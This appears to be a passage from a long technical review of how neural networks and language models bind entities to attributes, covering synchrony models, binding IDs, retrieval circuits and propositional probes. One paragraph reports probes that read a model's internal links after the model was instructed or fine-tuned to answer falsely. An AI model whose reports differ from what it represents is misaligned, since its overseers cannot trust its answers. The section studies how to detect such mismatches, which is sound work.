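Von der Malsburg, who described the superposition catastrophe, suggested that the brain avoids it through the timing of neural firing. Suppose the units for Ann, Bob, the drawer and the car all fire in a repeating cycle. Ann and the drawer fire together at the start of each cycle, and Bob and the car fire together halfway through. If Ann and Bob swapped beliefs, the same four units would be active, but Ann would fire with the car. Because the timing links each person to a belief, the network needs no unit for "Ann-thinks-drawer" and no grid of products.

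Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, used this idea to explain how people make rapid inferences while reading. In one example, the wolf is about to attack Little Red Riding Hood when it hears woodcutters nearby and decides to wait. To understand why, a reader has to work out that the girl would scream, that the woodcutters would hear her, realise a child was in danger and want to protect her, and that the wolf does not want to get hurt. People do this almost at once, so Shastri and Ajjanagadde argued that the brain must create each new binding within tens of milliseconds.

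Their system, SHRUTI, has a unit for each person or object and a unit for each role in a relation. To represent "John gave Mary a book", John's unit fires in phase with the "giver" unit, Mary's with "recipient" and the book's with "thing given". The system encodes the rule that whoever receives something owns it as connections from "recipient" to "owner" and from "thing given" to "thing owned". These connections make "owner" fire in phase with Mary's unit and "thing owned" in phase with the book's, which represents the inference that Mary owns the book. Another rule, that owners can sell what they own, then makes "seller" fire in Mary's phase too.

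Each step takes about one cycle, and many rules can apply at once. According to *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1993), the published version of the work, such a network could encode millions of facts and rules and still draw some kinds of inference in a few hundred milliseconds.

A cycle has room for only a few phases. Shastri and Ajjanagadde assumed a cycle of 10 milliseconds and pulses of 1 millisecond, which allows at most ten people or objects. Allowing for noise, they put the realistic number at about seven and expected cross-talk beyond that. The limit applies to people and objects, not to facts about them, so Mary can be recipient, owner and seller while using only one phase.

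A more serious limit for tracking beliefs is that the basic system cannot represent two facts involving the same relation. If Ann believes one thing and Bob another, the "believer" unit fires in both of their phases and the "thing believed" unit fires in the phases of both beliefs. Nothing then shows which belief is Ann's, which is the superposition catastrophe again. Giving the network several copies of each relation solves this, but Shastri (1992), in *Neurally Motivated Constraints on the Working Memory Capacity of a Production System*, put the limit at about three copies. A story in which four characters hold different beliefs would exceed it.

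*Distributed Representations of Structure* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1997) uses synchronised firing in LISA, a model of how people find analogies. LISA represents each person and role by a set of features. John might be human, adult and male, while the role of lover might include emotion and strength. For "John loves Sally", John's features fire in sync with those of the lover, and then Sally's features fire in sync with those of the beloved. For "Sally loves John", the same features fire in different combinations. Because LISA uses features, it can detect that a new situation resembles an old one even when the people and relations are not identical.

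LISA also has units that stand for whole statements, which it uses for long-term storage and nesting. To represent "Sally knows that John loves Sally", it binds the unit for "John loves Sally" to the role of the thing known. This keeps the inner and outer statements separate, but LISA has to recruit a new unit for each statement it stores. It therefore combines synchrony with the dedicated units that synchrony was supposed to make unnecessary, although it needs them only for statements it has processed, not for every possible statement.

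In *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally Plausible Cognitive Architecture*, Hummel and Holyoak derived LISA's capacity from measurements of the brain. If neurons fire about every 25 milliseconds with a precision of 4 to 6 milliseconds, LISA has room for four to six separate bindings. A simple statement takes two, one for each role, so LISA can work on two or three statements at a time. One belief each for Ann and Bob would already use four bindings.

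Hummel and Holyoak compared LISA with students on a puzzle that involves matching three boys with three dogs. Bill is smart and tall, Steve is smart, and Tom is timid and tall. Rover is hungry and friendly, Fido is hungry, and Blackie is frisky and friendly. The only consistent answer pairs Bill with Rover, Steve with Fido and Tom with Blackie, but neither the students nor LISA could find it reliably. Both did much better at matching the Gulf crisis of 1991 with the Second World War, where the meanings of the events guide the comparison. LISA handled about 100 statements on each side by working through them a few at a time.

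These results fit the idea that people can hold only a few bindings in mind at once. They are weaker evidence for synchrony, because a model whose working memory is small for some other reason could show the same pattern.

### Does the brain bind this way?

The main early evidence came from the visual cortex of cats. In 1989, Charles Gray and colleagues reported that neurons responding to separate parts of a scene fired in synchrony when bars of light moved across them in the same direction, but not when the bars moved in opposite directions. This is what we would expect if synchrony marks the parts of a single object. According to Shastri's summary of further findings from the same period, the neurons fired in cycles of about 12 to 28 milliseconds, usually within 3 milliseconds of each other. They could synchronise within a few cycles and stay synchronised for several hundred milliseconds.

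The figures are roughly what SHRUTI needs, but they do not give a precise capacity. Shastri took 28 milliseconds as the longest cycle and 6 milliseconds as a cautious estimate of the window within which firing counts as synchronous. Dividing the cycle by the window gives a capacity of fewer than five people or objects, whereas his headline estimate is about ten.

In an influential 1999 critique, Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon argued that synchrony could at best be the sign that binding has happened. Some other process would first have to determine which features belong together, and the theory did not explain how. They also doubted that neurons could detect the signal. A neuron in the cortex receives so many inputs that some will arrive together by chance, and they saw no good reason to think it responds to synchronous inputs in any special way. Finally, they argued that grouping features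 into objects depends on processing that happens after the early visual areas, where most of the evidence came from.

Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner tested the theory more directly in 2003. They showed monkeys two overlapping striped patterns that can look either like one moving surface or like two surfaces sliding over each other. If synchrony binds the patterns together, neurons should be more synchronised when the patterns look like one surface. Thiele and Stoner found less synchrony in that case. The theory's prediction clearly failed here, though the experiment covered only one kind of motion in one brain area and so cannot rule out the theory everywhere.

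Researchers still disagree about whether the brain binds by synchronised firing. In 2023 the neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema argued that the brain groups features by making the relevant neurons fire faster, without any need for them to oscillate or synchronise. On the other side, Doumas, Puebla and colleagues have extended LISA to explain how people apply what they have learned in one setting to a very different one. For vision, the evidence now seems to lean against synchrony as the general solution. But that evidence, from recordings in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, has much less bearing on how people remember who believes what.

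Another objection, which doesn't depend on the biology, is that synchrony has no direction. B. C. Love pointed out in 1998 that if two units fire together, their timing doesn't show which is the role and which is the filler. This does little harm when one is a person and the other a drawer, but it matters if Ann's belief is about Bob. Love also concluded that synchrony is poorly suited to nested structures. SHRUTI and LISA both supplement synchrony with separate kinds of unit for roles and for people, which avoids the problem of direction, and LISA handles nesting with units for whole statements.

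### Comparing the schemes

The schemes differ most in what they do when a story becomes longer or more deeply nested:

| Scheme | Capacity | A belief about a belief | Changing a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor products | Up to 100 holders exactly, using 10,000 numbers | 1,000,000 numbers | Subtract the old pair and add the new one |
| Holographic reduced representations | About three pairs in 512 numbers | The same size, with more noise | Subtract the old pair and add the new one, with some noise |
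| Synchrony | About four to ten phases at once | Needs a unit for the inner belief | Change the timing |

To change a belief stored as a tensor product, a network first has to look up the old belief and subtract it. Suppose Ann believes the key is in the drawer, then learns that it is in the cupboard. If the network adds Ann ⊗ cupboard without subtracting Ann ⊗ drawer, a question about Ann returns both locations with equal strength.

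When holders' vectors overlap, this can damage someone else's belief. If Bob's vector is (0.6, 0.8), looking up Ann's belief returns (1, 0.6, 0), which includes the leak from Bob. If the network subtracts this whole answer from what it has stored for Ann and adds the cupboard, the grid has the rows (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.8, 0). A question about Ann now correctly returns only the cupboard. But a question about Bob, which returned the car at full strength before the update, now returns 0.64 of the car and 0.6 of the cupboard, although Bob has learned nothing. A network could avoid this by subtracting only the drawer, but it would have to clean up the answer first.

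With synchrony, the unit for Ann only has to start firing in time with the unit for the cupboard, and no trace of the old pairing remains in the timing. But the binding lasts only as long as the firing, so the network must keep a copy elsewhere if a belief mentioned on the first page of a novel is needed on the last.

### From outer products to attention

A memory that adds up outer products can do more than represent sentences. Plate describes many "matrix memories" that store pairs of items this way and use one item of a pair to retrieve the other. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network that writes to such a memory while it processes its input. The memory consists of connection weights called fast weights, because they change during processing, whereas ordinary weights change only during training.

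For each piece of input, the network produces a key k and a value v and adds their outer product to the memory. When it later sends in a query q, it gets back

(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + (q·k₃)v₃ + …

This is the sum that Smolensky's network computes when queried about Ann, with holders as keys and places as values. An attention head does something very similar when it compares a query with every key and uses the results to weight the values. In 2021, Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that the two are mathematically equivalent for linear attention, apart from a step that rescales the output. Linear attention is a variant that needs less compute and omits the softmax, the function that ordinary attention uses to turn dot products into weights.

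Because of this equivalence, linear attention has the same cross-talk. If its keys have 100 numbers each, it cannot keep more than 100 pairs completely separate, however long the text is. Schlag and colleagues also proposed replacing plain addition with a rule that looks up the old value for a key and moves it towards the new one, much like the update to Ann's belief described above. Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in 2025, uses a later version of that rule in three out of every four layers.

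Softmax attention, which standard transformers use, keeps every key and value separately instead of adding them into one grid. The memory it needs therefore grows with the text, but storing Bob's belief does not disturb what the model has stored for Ann. Any mixing happens when the model reads the information back.

Softmax also raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so more weight on one key means less on the others. Suppose the key at "drawer" is Ann's vector, the key at "car" is Bob's overlapping one, and the query is Ann's. If the scores are 1 and 0.6, softmax gives the drawer only 60% of the weight. But training can make queries and keys longer, which multiplies the scores. If they rise to 10 and 6, the drawer gets 98%. If Carol also thinks the key is in the car, and her vector overlaps Ann's as much as Bob's does, the drawer still gets 96%, whereas simple linear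 attention would give the car more weight. Multiplying the scores would not help linear attention, because all its weights would grow by the same factor.

Softmax attention can suppress cross-talk between entities whose vectors overlap substantially, if the right key still scores clearly higher than the others. If two entities' keys are almost identical, attention will blend their beliefs or pick the wrong one.

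The equivalence between attention and outer products explains how a model could look up Ann's belief, but not what kind of mark connects "drawer" with Ann. The mark could be Ann's own vector, as in the example, or an arbitrary mark that the model puts on both Ann and the drawer, which would serve the same purpose as a shared phase in SHRUTI. Feng and Steinhardt looked for marks of this second kind in trained language models and called them binding IDs.

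## How do language models link an entity to its attributes?

In 2023 Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a language model puts the same abstract tag, called a binding ID, on a person and on whatever the text links to that person. In one of their test passages, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. On their account, Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. The model stores each tag in the vector at the tagged word, together with information about the word. To answer which city Bob lives in, it finds the country whose tag matches Bob's, which is Thailand, and outputs "Bangkok".

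The tag doesn't depend on the particular name or country. If the first sentence were about Carol and Japan, those words would get the tag that Alice and France got. In the key story, "Ann" and "drawer" would share the first tag, and "Bob" and "car" would share the second.

### Testing the tags

Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions on LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta. The first, which they call factorizability, is that the vector at a country should contain nothing relevant to the answer except the country and its tag. They ran the model on a second passage with different people and countries, say Carol in Japan and Dave in Peru, and replaced the activations at "France" in the first passage with those at "Japan". The model then favoured Japan's capital for Alice, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. If the activations at "Japan" had contained a link to Carol herself, the replacement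 should not have led the model to associate Japan with Alice.

To test the second prediction, position independence, Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the apparent positions of Alice and Bob. They could do this without changing either name's vector because LLaMA models apply position information separately at every layer and don't store it in the residual stream. The model's answers hardly changed, which rules out the simpler explanation that it pairs each person with the nearest country, since its answers would then have swapped.

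Moving the countries slightly raised the probability of whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of which person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards recent words and correct for it when they score answers. That seems fair, because a bias that favours the same country for both people can't carry information about who lives where.

### Swapping the tags

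They then tested the tags more directly, on the assumption that the model simply adds a tag to the vector for the word:

vector at the k-th person = f(person) + b(k)

vector at the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

The tags b(k) and c(k) need not be the same vector, as long as the model can match one with the other. Researchers can't observe a tag on its own, but they can easily estimate the difference between two tags. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the vector at the first country from the vector at the second and averaged the result over 500 passages. Averaging cancels out the particular countries and leaves c(2) − c(1). Adding this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracting it from the vector at "Thailand" should swap the tags without changing the countries.

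The table gives the model's accuracy, where the correct answer is the one in the original passage:

| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| People's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because the second swap undid the first. If the swaps had merely damaged the model, doing both should have caused more damage. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

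The distance between tags also matters. In the smaller LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with mixtures of real ones. The model could distinguish two entity-attribute pairs when their tags were far apart, even if it had never produced those tags itself, but accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when the tags were close together. This resembles the cross-talk between holders with overlapping vectors in Smolensky's scheme.

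### How general are the tags?

The same tags work in different kinds of text. Feng and Steinhardt took passages about three people and their capitals and replaced the differences between the tags with differences measured in other text. With differences from other passages about capitals, the model was right 88% of the time. Sentences that listed all the people before all the countries gave 87%, passages about favourite foods 80%, and descriptions of coloured shapes 71%. Short biographies, in which each attribute is a whole sentence, gave only 47%. Random vectors gave 31%, about the same as chance.

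The model can also reason from a swapped link. In one test on LLaMA-65b, the question included statements that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asked for someone's favourite colour. Swapping one set of tags cut accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and swapping both sets restored nearly all of it. Swaps also worked in tests on sentences that joined a name, a country and a hobby, whichever of the three was asked for. This is encouraging for beliefs, which join a holder, an attitude and a content, although none of these passages was about beliefs.

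Feng and Steinhardt found the tags in every sufficiently large model they examined from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. But they also found a task that worked differently. They gave Tulu-13b, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, two labelled options ("C: Negative" and "A: Positive") followed by a film review to classify. They then copied in the activations at the end of "Negative" from a prompt in which its label was A. If the model were using tags, this should have changed nothing, because "Negative" came first in both prompts and would have had the same tag. Instead, the model almost always switched to the other labels. It had evidently stored the label itself at the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

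### First, second, third

In the 2023 experiments, the first pair always had the first tag and the second pair always had the second, so the tag might simply record order of mention. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) gives good evidence that it largely does. Dai and colleagues used passages that place seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, each followed by a question about what one box contains. They collected the model's vectors for the box in the question and looked for the directions in which these varied most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the boxes lined up along one direction in order of mention, whatever their labels. Dai and colleagues call a box's position along this direction its ordering ID.

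Dai and colleagues could steer the model's answers by moving a box along the line. As they shifted Box Z from one step to six, the model answered that it contained the stone, the map, the map again, the string, the watch and then the meat. The control was imperfect, since the map appeared twice and the coat was skipped. They explain that each rank covers a range of values on the line, so a step of fixed size can fall short of the next range or jump over it. Averaged over many passages, each object gained most from roughly the number of steps that matched its rank. They found the same kind of direction in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

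Dai and colleagues separated a box's rank in the list from its distance into the text by putting filler words in front of the list. The filler moved every box further into the text without changing its rank. A box's place on the line was highly correlated with its rank and almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler.

The researchers also rewrote the passages so that the objects and boxes were scattered about, with no object inside any box. Objects and boxes of the same rank still matched almost as closely as before, so a shared ordering ID doesn't mean that the text links two things. If a passage introduced Ann before Bob and then continued, "The car is where Bob would look, but Ann prefers the drawer," a model that relied on rank alone would link Ann to the car because it was the first place mentioned.

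Models can use wording as well as order to link an entity to its attributes, at least in simple cases. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tested text that introduced two people and then referred to them as "the former" and "the latter". Each phrase had a tag similar to that of the person it referred to, even when "the latter" came first. In other tests, order still had some influence on the tags, and the model's own answers became fragile when the text presented information in an unusual order. The model seems to rely on order by default but can override it when the wording makes the link clear.

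Dai and colleagues changed the box only in the question, not at its first mention in the list. Their results therefore show how the model uses order to find an answer, but not how it assigns ranks.

### The heads that do the looking up

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced the reading of these tags to particular attention heads in Llama-7B, again with seven objects in seven boxes. They replaced the signal from one head to another with the signal from a scrambled passage and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They started from the heads with the most direct effect on the answer and worked backwards, finding a circuit of 72 heads in four groups.

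Suppose a model is asked what Box F contains. One group of attention heads, at the earlier mention of Box F, gathers information about the surrounding clause. A second group, at "F" in the question, picks up the matching object's position in the list. A third group passes this position to the last word of the question. The final group uses it to attend to the right object, such as "apple", and copies that word into the answer. The first group's role is the least certain, because Prakash and colleagues inferred it only from where those heads attend.

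The middle groups of heads passed on the object's place in the list rather than the word "apple" or the letter F. Experimenters copied these heads' outputs from a passage in which the right answer was the third object into the model's run on the original passage. The model then tended to name the third object in the original passage. This fits the ordering ID well. Prakash later called this kind of retrieval "lookback" in work on stories about beliefs.

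When the model's other attention heads were all replaced by their average output, the circuit still answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the full model. Random circuits of the same size scored zero, and guessing among the objects would give 14%. The full model was wrong about a third of the time, so the mechanism described here often failed.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, improved the mechanism without replacing it. Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. The one fine-tuned on conversations with users scored 67%. The two fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to the box task. Using only the 72 heads of the original circuit, the conversation model scored 65% and the arithmetic models scored 72% or 73%. The arithmetic models had larger circuits of about 175 heads, which roughly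 included the original circuit and worked in the same way.

To find where the improvement came from, the experimenters copied activations from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B while both processed the same passage. Replacing the output of the final group, which fetches the object, was enough for Llama-7B to match the fine-tuned model. So the base model could already find the right box, and training made it better at retrieving the object inside it. The experiment covered only one small model and one task, and more extensive training could have larger effects.

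### What later work has revised

A single rank can't distinguish a person's attributes when a text gives several facts about each person. Suppose Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. A tag for "second person" fits both Austin and Berlin. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) propose a grid instead of a single ordering. One coordinate identifies the person and the other the relation, so Berlin is in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

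Researchers found grids in the internal vectors of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, with one coordinate for the relation and the other for the person. The signal was clearest in the middle layers. Shifting a vector along the relation coordinate made the model favour the city for a different relation, and shifting it along the person coordinate made it favour a different person's city. Disturbing the grid lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing random directions had little effect.

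The second coordinate also reflects meaning. In some passages, Bob worked as a coach and an editor but hated being a guard and disliked being a student. The vectors for the two roles he disliked lay close together, and apart from the other two. A model could use such a coordinate to separate what Ann hopes from what she believes. But if similar attitudes lie close together, the model might confuse "hopes" with "expects" more easily than with "fears". These experiments did not test this.

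The grid also seems to occupy different parts of the activation space for different subjects, such as cities and occupations. A readout trained on one subject often did poorly on another until Dai and colleagues shifted the vectors by the average difference between the two. They take this as evidence that the grids have a common structure. The evidence is weaker if they calculated a separate shift for each cell, as their formula suggests, because that would align the grids whatever their original shape. Still, Feng and Steinhardt transferred only differences between tags, which would stay the same if the whole grid moved.

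In another revision, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that retrieval by order becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists. Researchers still use the 2023 swap as a standard test. For example, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applies it to the person named in the question, with names that were not used to estimate the tags.

### Learning to bind

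Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, observed a binding mechanism develop as they trained a small transformer from scratch. They trained it only on short programs, each followed by a request for the value of one variable. In a simplified example, "a = 1, d = 2, b = a, c = b", the network has to find the value of c by going from c to b, from b to a, and from a to 1, while ignoring d. The actual programs had 16 assignments, with up to four steps to the answer and many irrelevant chains.

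The network went through three phases. For the first 800 training steps it learned only that the answer was a digit, and got about 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there until about step 14,000, while the network mostly answered with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often worked because the longer chains tended to start near the top. In the last phase the network learned to follow the chains, and accuracy rose to 99% and eventually above 99.9%. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases.

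The final network generalized well beyond its training examples. It did about as well when Wu and colleagues withheld a tenth of the variable-number combinations from training. It also followed chains of up to 13 steps with high accuracy if the answer was not near the top of the program. On these tests, it had few of the arbitrary gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected in a network without built-in symbols.

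The network was systematic on most problems, but it kept a shortcut it had learned earlier, which was to answer with the number on the first line. It overrode this shortcut only when following the chain gave a different answer. The shortcut depended on the usual program length, so when the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, even though some of these problems were among the easiest.

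Wu and colleagues traced a value through the network by replacing activations. In the example, attention heads would copy the 1 from the first line to "b = a", then to "c = b", and finally to the answer. In longer chains, the network reused one head for both the second and third steps. It also seems to have tracked only the values needed for the answer, since a simple probe at the end of each line could recover the complete list of variables and values at most 9% of the time.

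The information at each value included the name of its variable, which the tags in language models do not include. Swapping the directions that encoded the name changed the network's answer as predicted 87% of the time. This looks more like direct binding than an abstract tag, so a transformer can bind systematically without binding IDs. The network had a fixed set of 26 variable names, which may have made tags unnecessary.

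### Reading out who goes with what

If a model marks linked words with matching tags, an observer should be able to read the links from its activations without asking the model any questions. Feng and colleagues built propositional probes to do this. The probes take the activations for a short text and produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" and "Laura works as a teacher".

The tool has two parts. The first is a set of ordinary content probes, one each for names, countries, foods and occupations. Each probe takes one word's vector and outputs either an item from its list, such as "Italy", or nothing. The second part measures how well the tags on two words match. For each country, food or occupation found, the tool picks the name whose tag matches best and joins the two into a statement.

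Finding the directions that hold the tags was the hard part. Feng and colleagues took a passage with two people and moved both pairs of tags to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then considered adding a small vector x to the first person and y to that person's country, while subtracting x and y from the other pair. If x and y match, this gives the two pairs different tags again, and the probability of a correct answer, F(x, y), rises above one half. The matrix

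H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

records which changes to a person match which changes to a country. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120 in the model, were enough to swap people's links. They also worked for a third person, although Feng and colleagues had computed them from passages with two. A standard method, which used gradient descent (a long series of small improvements) to find directions from two-person passages, could not reliably swap the second and third people.

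Feng and colleagues trained the content probes on simple sentences and tested the whole tool on Tulu-2-13b. The test texts were short stories based on six facts about two people, in English and in Spanish translation. They scored each set of statements by its overlap with the true set, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Text | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 0.99 | 1.00 |
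| Stories | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The probes got all six facts right in 55% of the English stories, compared with 93% when the model was asked for the facts. Much of the shortfall came from the content probes, which sometimes missed a food or an occupation. When random directions replaced the tag directions, the probes almost never got all six right.

The probes were most useful when the model's answers could not be trusted. In one test, an instruction to answer falsely preceded the simple sentences. The score for the model's answers fell to 0.49, while the probes' score stayed at 0.99. In another, Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Its answers then scored zero, and the probes scored 0.68. The model had apparently formed most of the links correctly but did not report them. In the terms used for Ann and Bob, these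 are use errors, so a remedy aimed at binding would not fix them.

The results were less clear for gender stereotypes. The passages stated the sex of people in two occupations, sometimes against the stereotype, as with a female CEO. Both the model's answers and the probes were more accurate when the passage fitted the stereotype, but the difference was much smaller for the probes. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model forms the links and how it uses them. Another possibility is that the probes were detecting something besides the tags. In the same setting, the grid method of Dai and colleagues scored 95% on passages that fitted the stereotype and 94% on those that did not, which gives some support to this explanation.

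The tool is still far from being able to monitor real documents. Its vocabulary is limited to four short lists of words. With three people, its measure of matching could not clearly separate the second from the third, even though swapping their tags worked. The tool also extracts simple facts about people, not beliefs. A version for beliefs would have to distinguish "the key is in the drawer" from "Ann thinks the key is in the drawer", which the current tool does not do.

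### Are the tags tensor products?

Binding IDs and tensor products both combine an item with a marker that doesn't depend on the item, so the same mechanism works if "Ann" and "Bob" swap places. Both find answers with dot products and fail when markers are too similar.

The main difference is that a tensor product multiplies, whereas a model adds a tag. Addition would be useless if the model then combined everything into one vector. With tags t₁ and t₂, the key story would become

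(Ann + t₁) + (drawer + t₁) + (Bob + t₂) + (car + t₂).

Swapping the drawer and the car would change Smolensky's sum but leaves this one unchanged, which is the superposition catastrophe. Tags still work in a transformer because each word keeps its own vector, so t₁ stays with "drawer" and t₂ with "car". Attention does the multiplication later, when it compares the tag in the question with the tag on each word. Like synchronised firing, the tags mark two items as a pair without merging them.

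The swap experiments favour addition but don't exclude products. If a model multiplied each country's representation by its tag, the part that all countries share would give the same product with a given tag, whatever the country. That shared product would behave exactly like an added tag, and the averaging in the swap experiments would pick it up. The swaps do show that the shared product would be enough to control the answer. The model may also store products specific to each country, but these tasks didn't require them.

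These experiments also leave out the cases where products would help most. In "Carol thinks that Ann thinks the key is in the drawer", a shared tag would show that the words belong together but not who is thinking about whom. The passages also never require a word's vector to hold more than one pair. If one word had to hold facts about both Ann and Bob, adding the facts and tags together would mix them up again, and the model would need either products or a separate part of the vector for each person.

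## What happens with many entities, or with two on one word?

The experiments on binding IDs mostly used two or three people, and the longest lists had seven boxes. A novel or a long email thread can mention twenty people. *Mixing Mechanisms* examined how nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, look up an item in texts with up to twenty groups of linked items, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, in *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, report that as the lists grew, accuracy stayed above 98%, but the models relied less on order of mention, which earlier work had identified as their main way of finding an answer.

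### Three ways to look up an answer

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea", followed by the question of what Tim loves. With positional retrieval, the model finds that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves that pair's item, as described in the work on ordering IDs. With lexical retrieval, it searches for the item marked with Tim's name. With reflexive retrieval, an earlier step has picked out "tea", and the model follows a pointer that leads only to that word.

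All three lead to "tea", so the researchers used an interchange intervention to separate them. They wrote another text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They took the vector at the last token of this prompt, at the layer just before the model fetches its answer, and copied it into the model's run on the original text. The new answer depends on what the vector contains:

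| Content of the copied vector | Match in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Name: Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |

If the vector contained none of these, the model would still answer "tea".

The last row needs a further check, because "pie" is also the correct answer for the other text, so the copied vector might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. The researchers therefore changed the other text so that its answer was a word missing from the original, such as "cod". The model did not output "cod", which suggests that the vector held a pointer with no target in the original text. When they copied the vector one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model output "cod".

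Models use reflexive retrieval because attention only reaches earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't carry anything about tea, because that word comes later. For the question "Who loves tea?", a search for a name marked with "tea" would therefore find nothing. Instead, the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea", collects it when "tea" comes up again in the question, and follows it back to "Tim". When the researchers blocked attention between the two mentions of the shared word, the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, fell to 6% on questions of this kind. But on questions about an item that came later in its group, accuracy stayed at 90% even when they blocked attention from the word in the question to the whole list.

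Answering "Where does Ann think the key is?" requires the later item, and answering "Who thinks the key is in the drawer?" requires the earlier one. If these results carry over to beliefs, a model uses partly different mechanisms for the two questions and may be better at one than the other.

### Position becomes blurred

With twenty groups, the positional signal determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. The rest followed the name or the pointer, or came from a different group, usually one near the indicated position.

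A simple formula reproduces this pattern. Each group i gets the score

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r],

where p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. In the example with Ann and Tim, they are 2, 1 and 3. N is a bell curve centred on p, so position raises the scores of several neighbouring groups at once. The square brackets equal one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise, so the name and the pointer each raise the score of a single group. The width of the bell curve depends on how far down the list of n groups p is:

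σ(p) = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ.

The researchers fitted the weights and α, β and γ to the behaviour of Gemma-2-2B. They used every combination of p, l and r for twenty groups and held some back for testing. They scored the formula by how closely its probabilities matched the model's. The full formula scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that always chose group p scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all twenty groups as equally likely. A version with all three signals, but with position pointing to exactly one group, scored 0.85, so the blur is part of how the model behaves.

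How much the pointer and the name matter depends on which item the question asks for. When it asked for the first item in a group, removing the pointer from the formula cut the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the name hardly changed it. When it asked for the last item, removing the name cut the score from 0.94 to 0.75, while removing the pointer made little difference.

These interventions make the three signals indicate different groups. In ordinary text the signals all indicate the same group, which explains how accuracy can stay so high when position is unreliable. When the researchers made position indicate the same group as the name or the pointer, the model consistently chose that group.

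The blur could still cause binding errors in texts where the other signals are weak. In one test, the copied vector carried a name that did not appear in the original text. The model relied on position instead, and its answers scattered around the group that position indicated. Similar errors might occur in a contract that calls the same person "Ms Okafor" on one page and "the guarantor" on another, although a capable model could well have linked the two descriptions already.

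The number of groups matters more than the length of the text. Padding shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as a list of twenty groups changed the results only slightly. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, names had less influence, and position gave almost no information about groups in the first half of the text, except for the very first group. *Mixing Mechanisms* suggests that this may explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

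In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found two of the three signals inside individual attention heads of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. In lists of nine objects and their boxes, each head used two or three directions to match order and nine or ten others to match names. Changing either set moved some of the head's attention to a different box, and changing both moved most of it.

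Some models recall long lists poorly. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested small open models on lists that assigned a one-word task to each entity. It measured the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance. This ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test could measure, with a median of 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones. Larger models generally did better. In a finer-grained test of models with up to 3 billion parameters, doubling a model's size typically multiplied the halfway point by about 1.8. The older Pythia models were an exception in the wider test, where their halfway point stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The format of the test probably matters too, since Qwen2.5-7B reached the halfway point at 16 pairs, yet *Mixing Mechanisms*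 used its instruction-tuned version on lists of twenty.

### Two characters in one vector

In all these tests, each item belonged to one group. But attention copies information forward, so the vector at a word about Bob may also contain information about Alice, who was mentioned just before him. In April 2026, a team of interpretability researchers reported how models keep information about the two separate, working mainly with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

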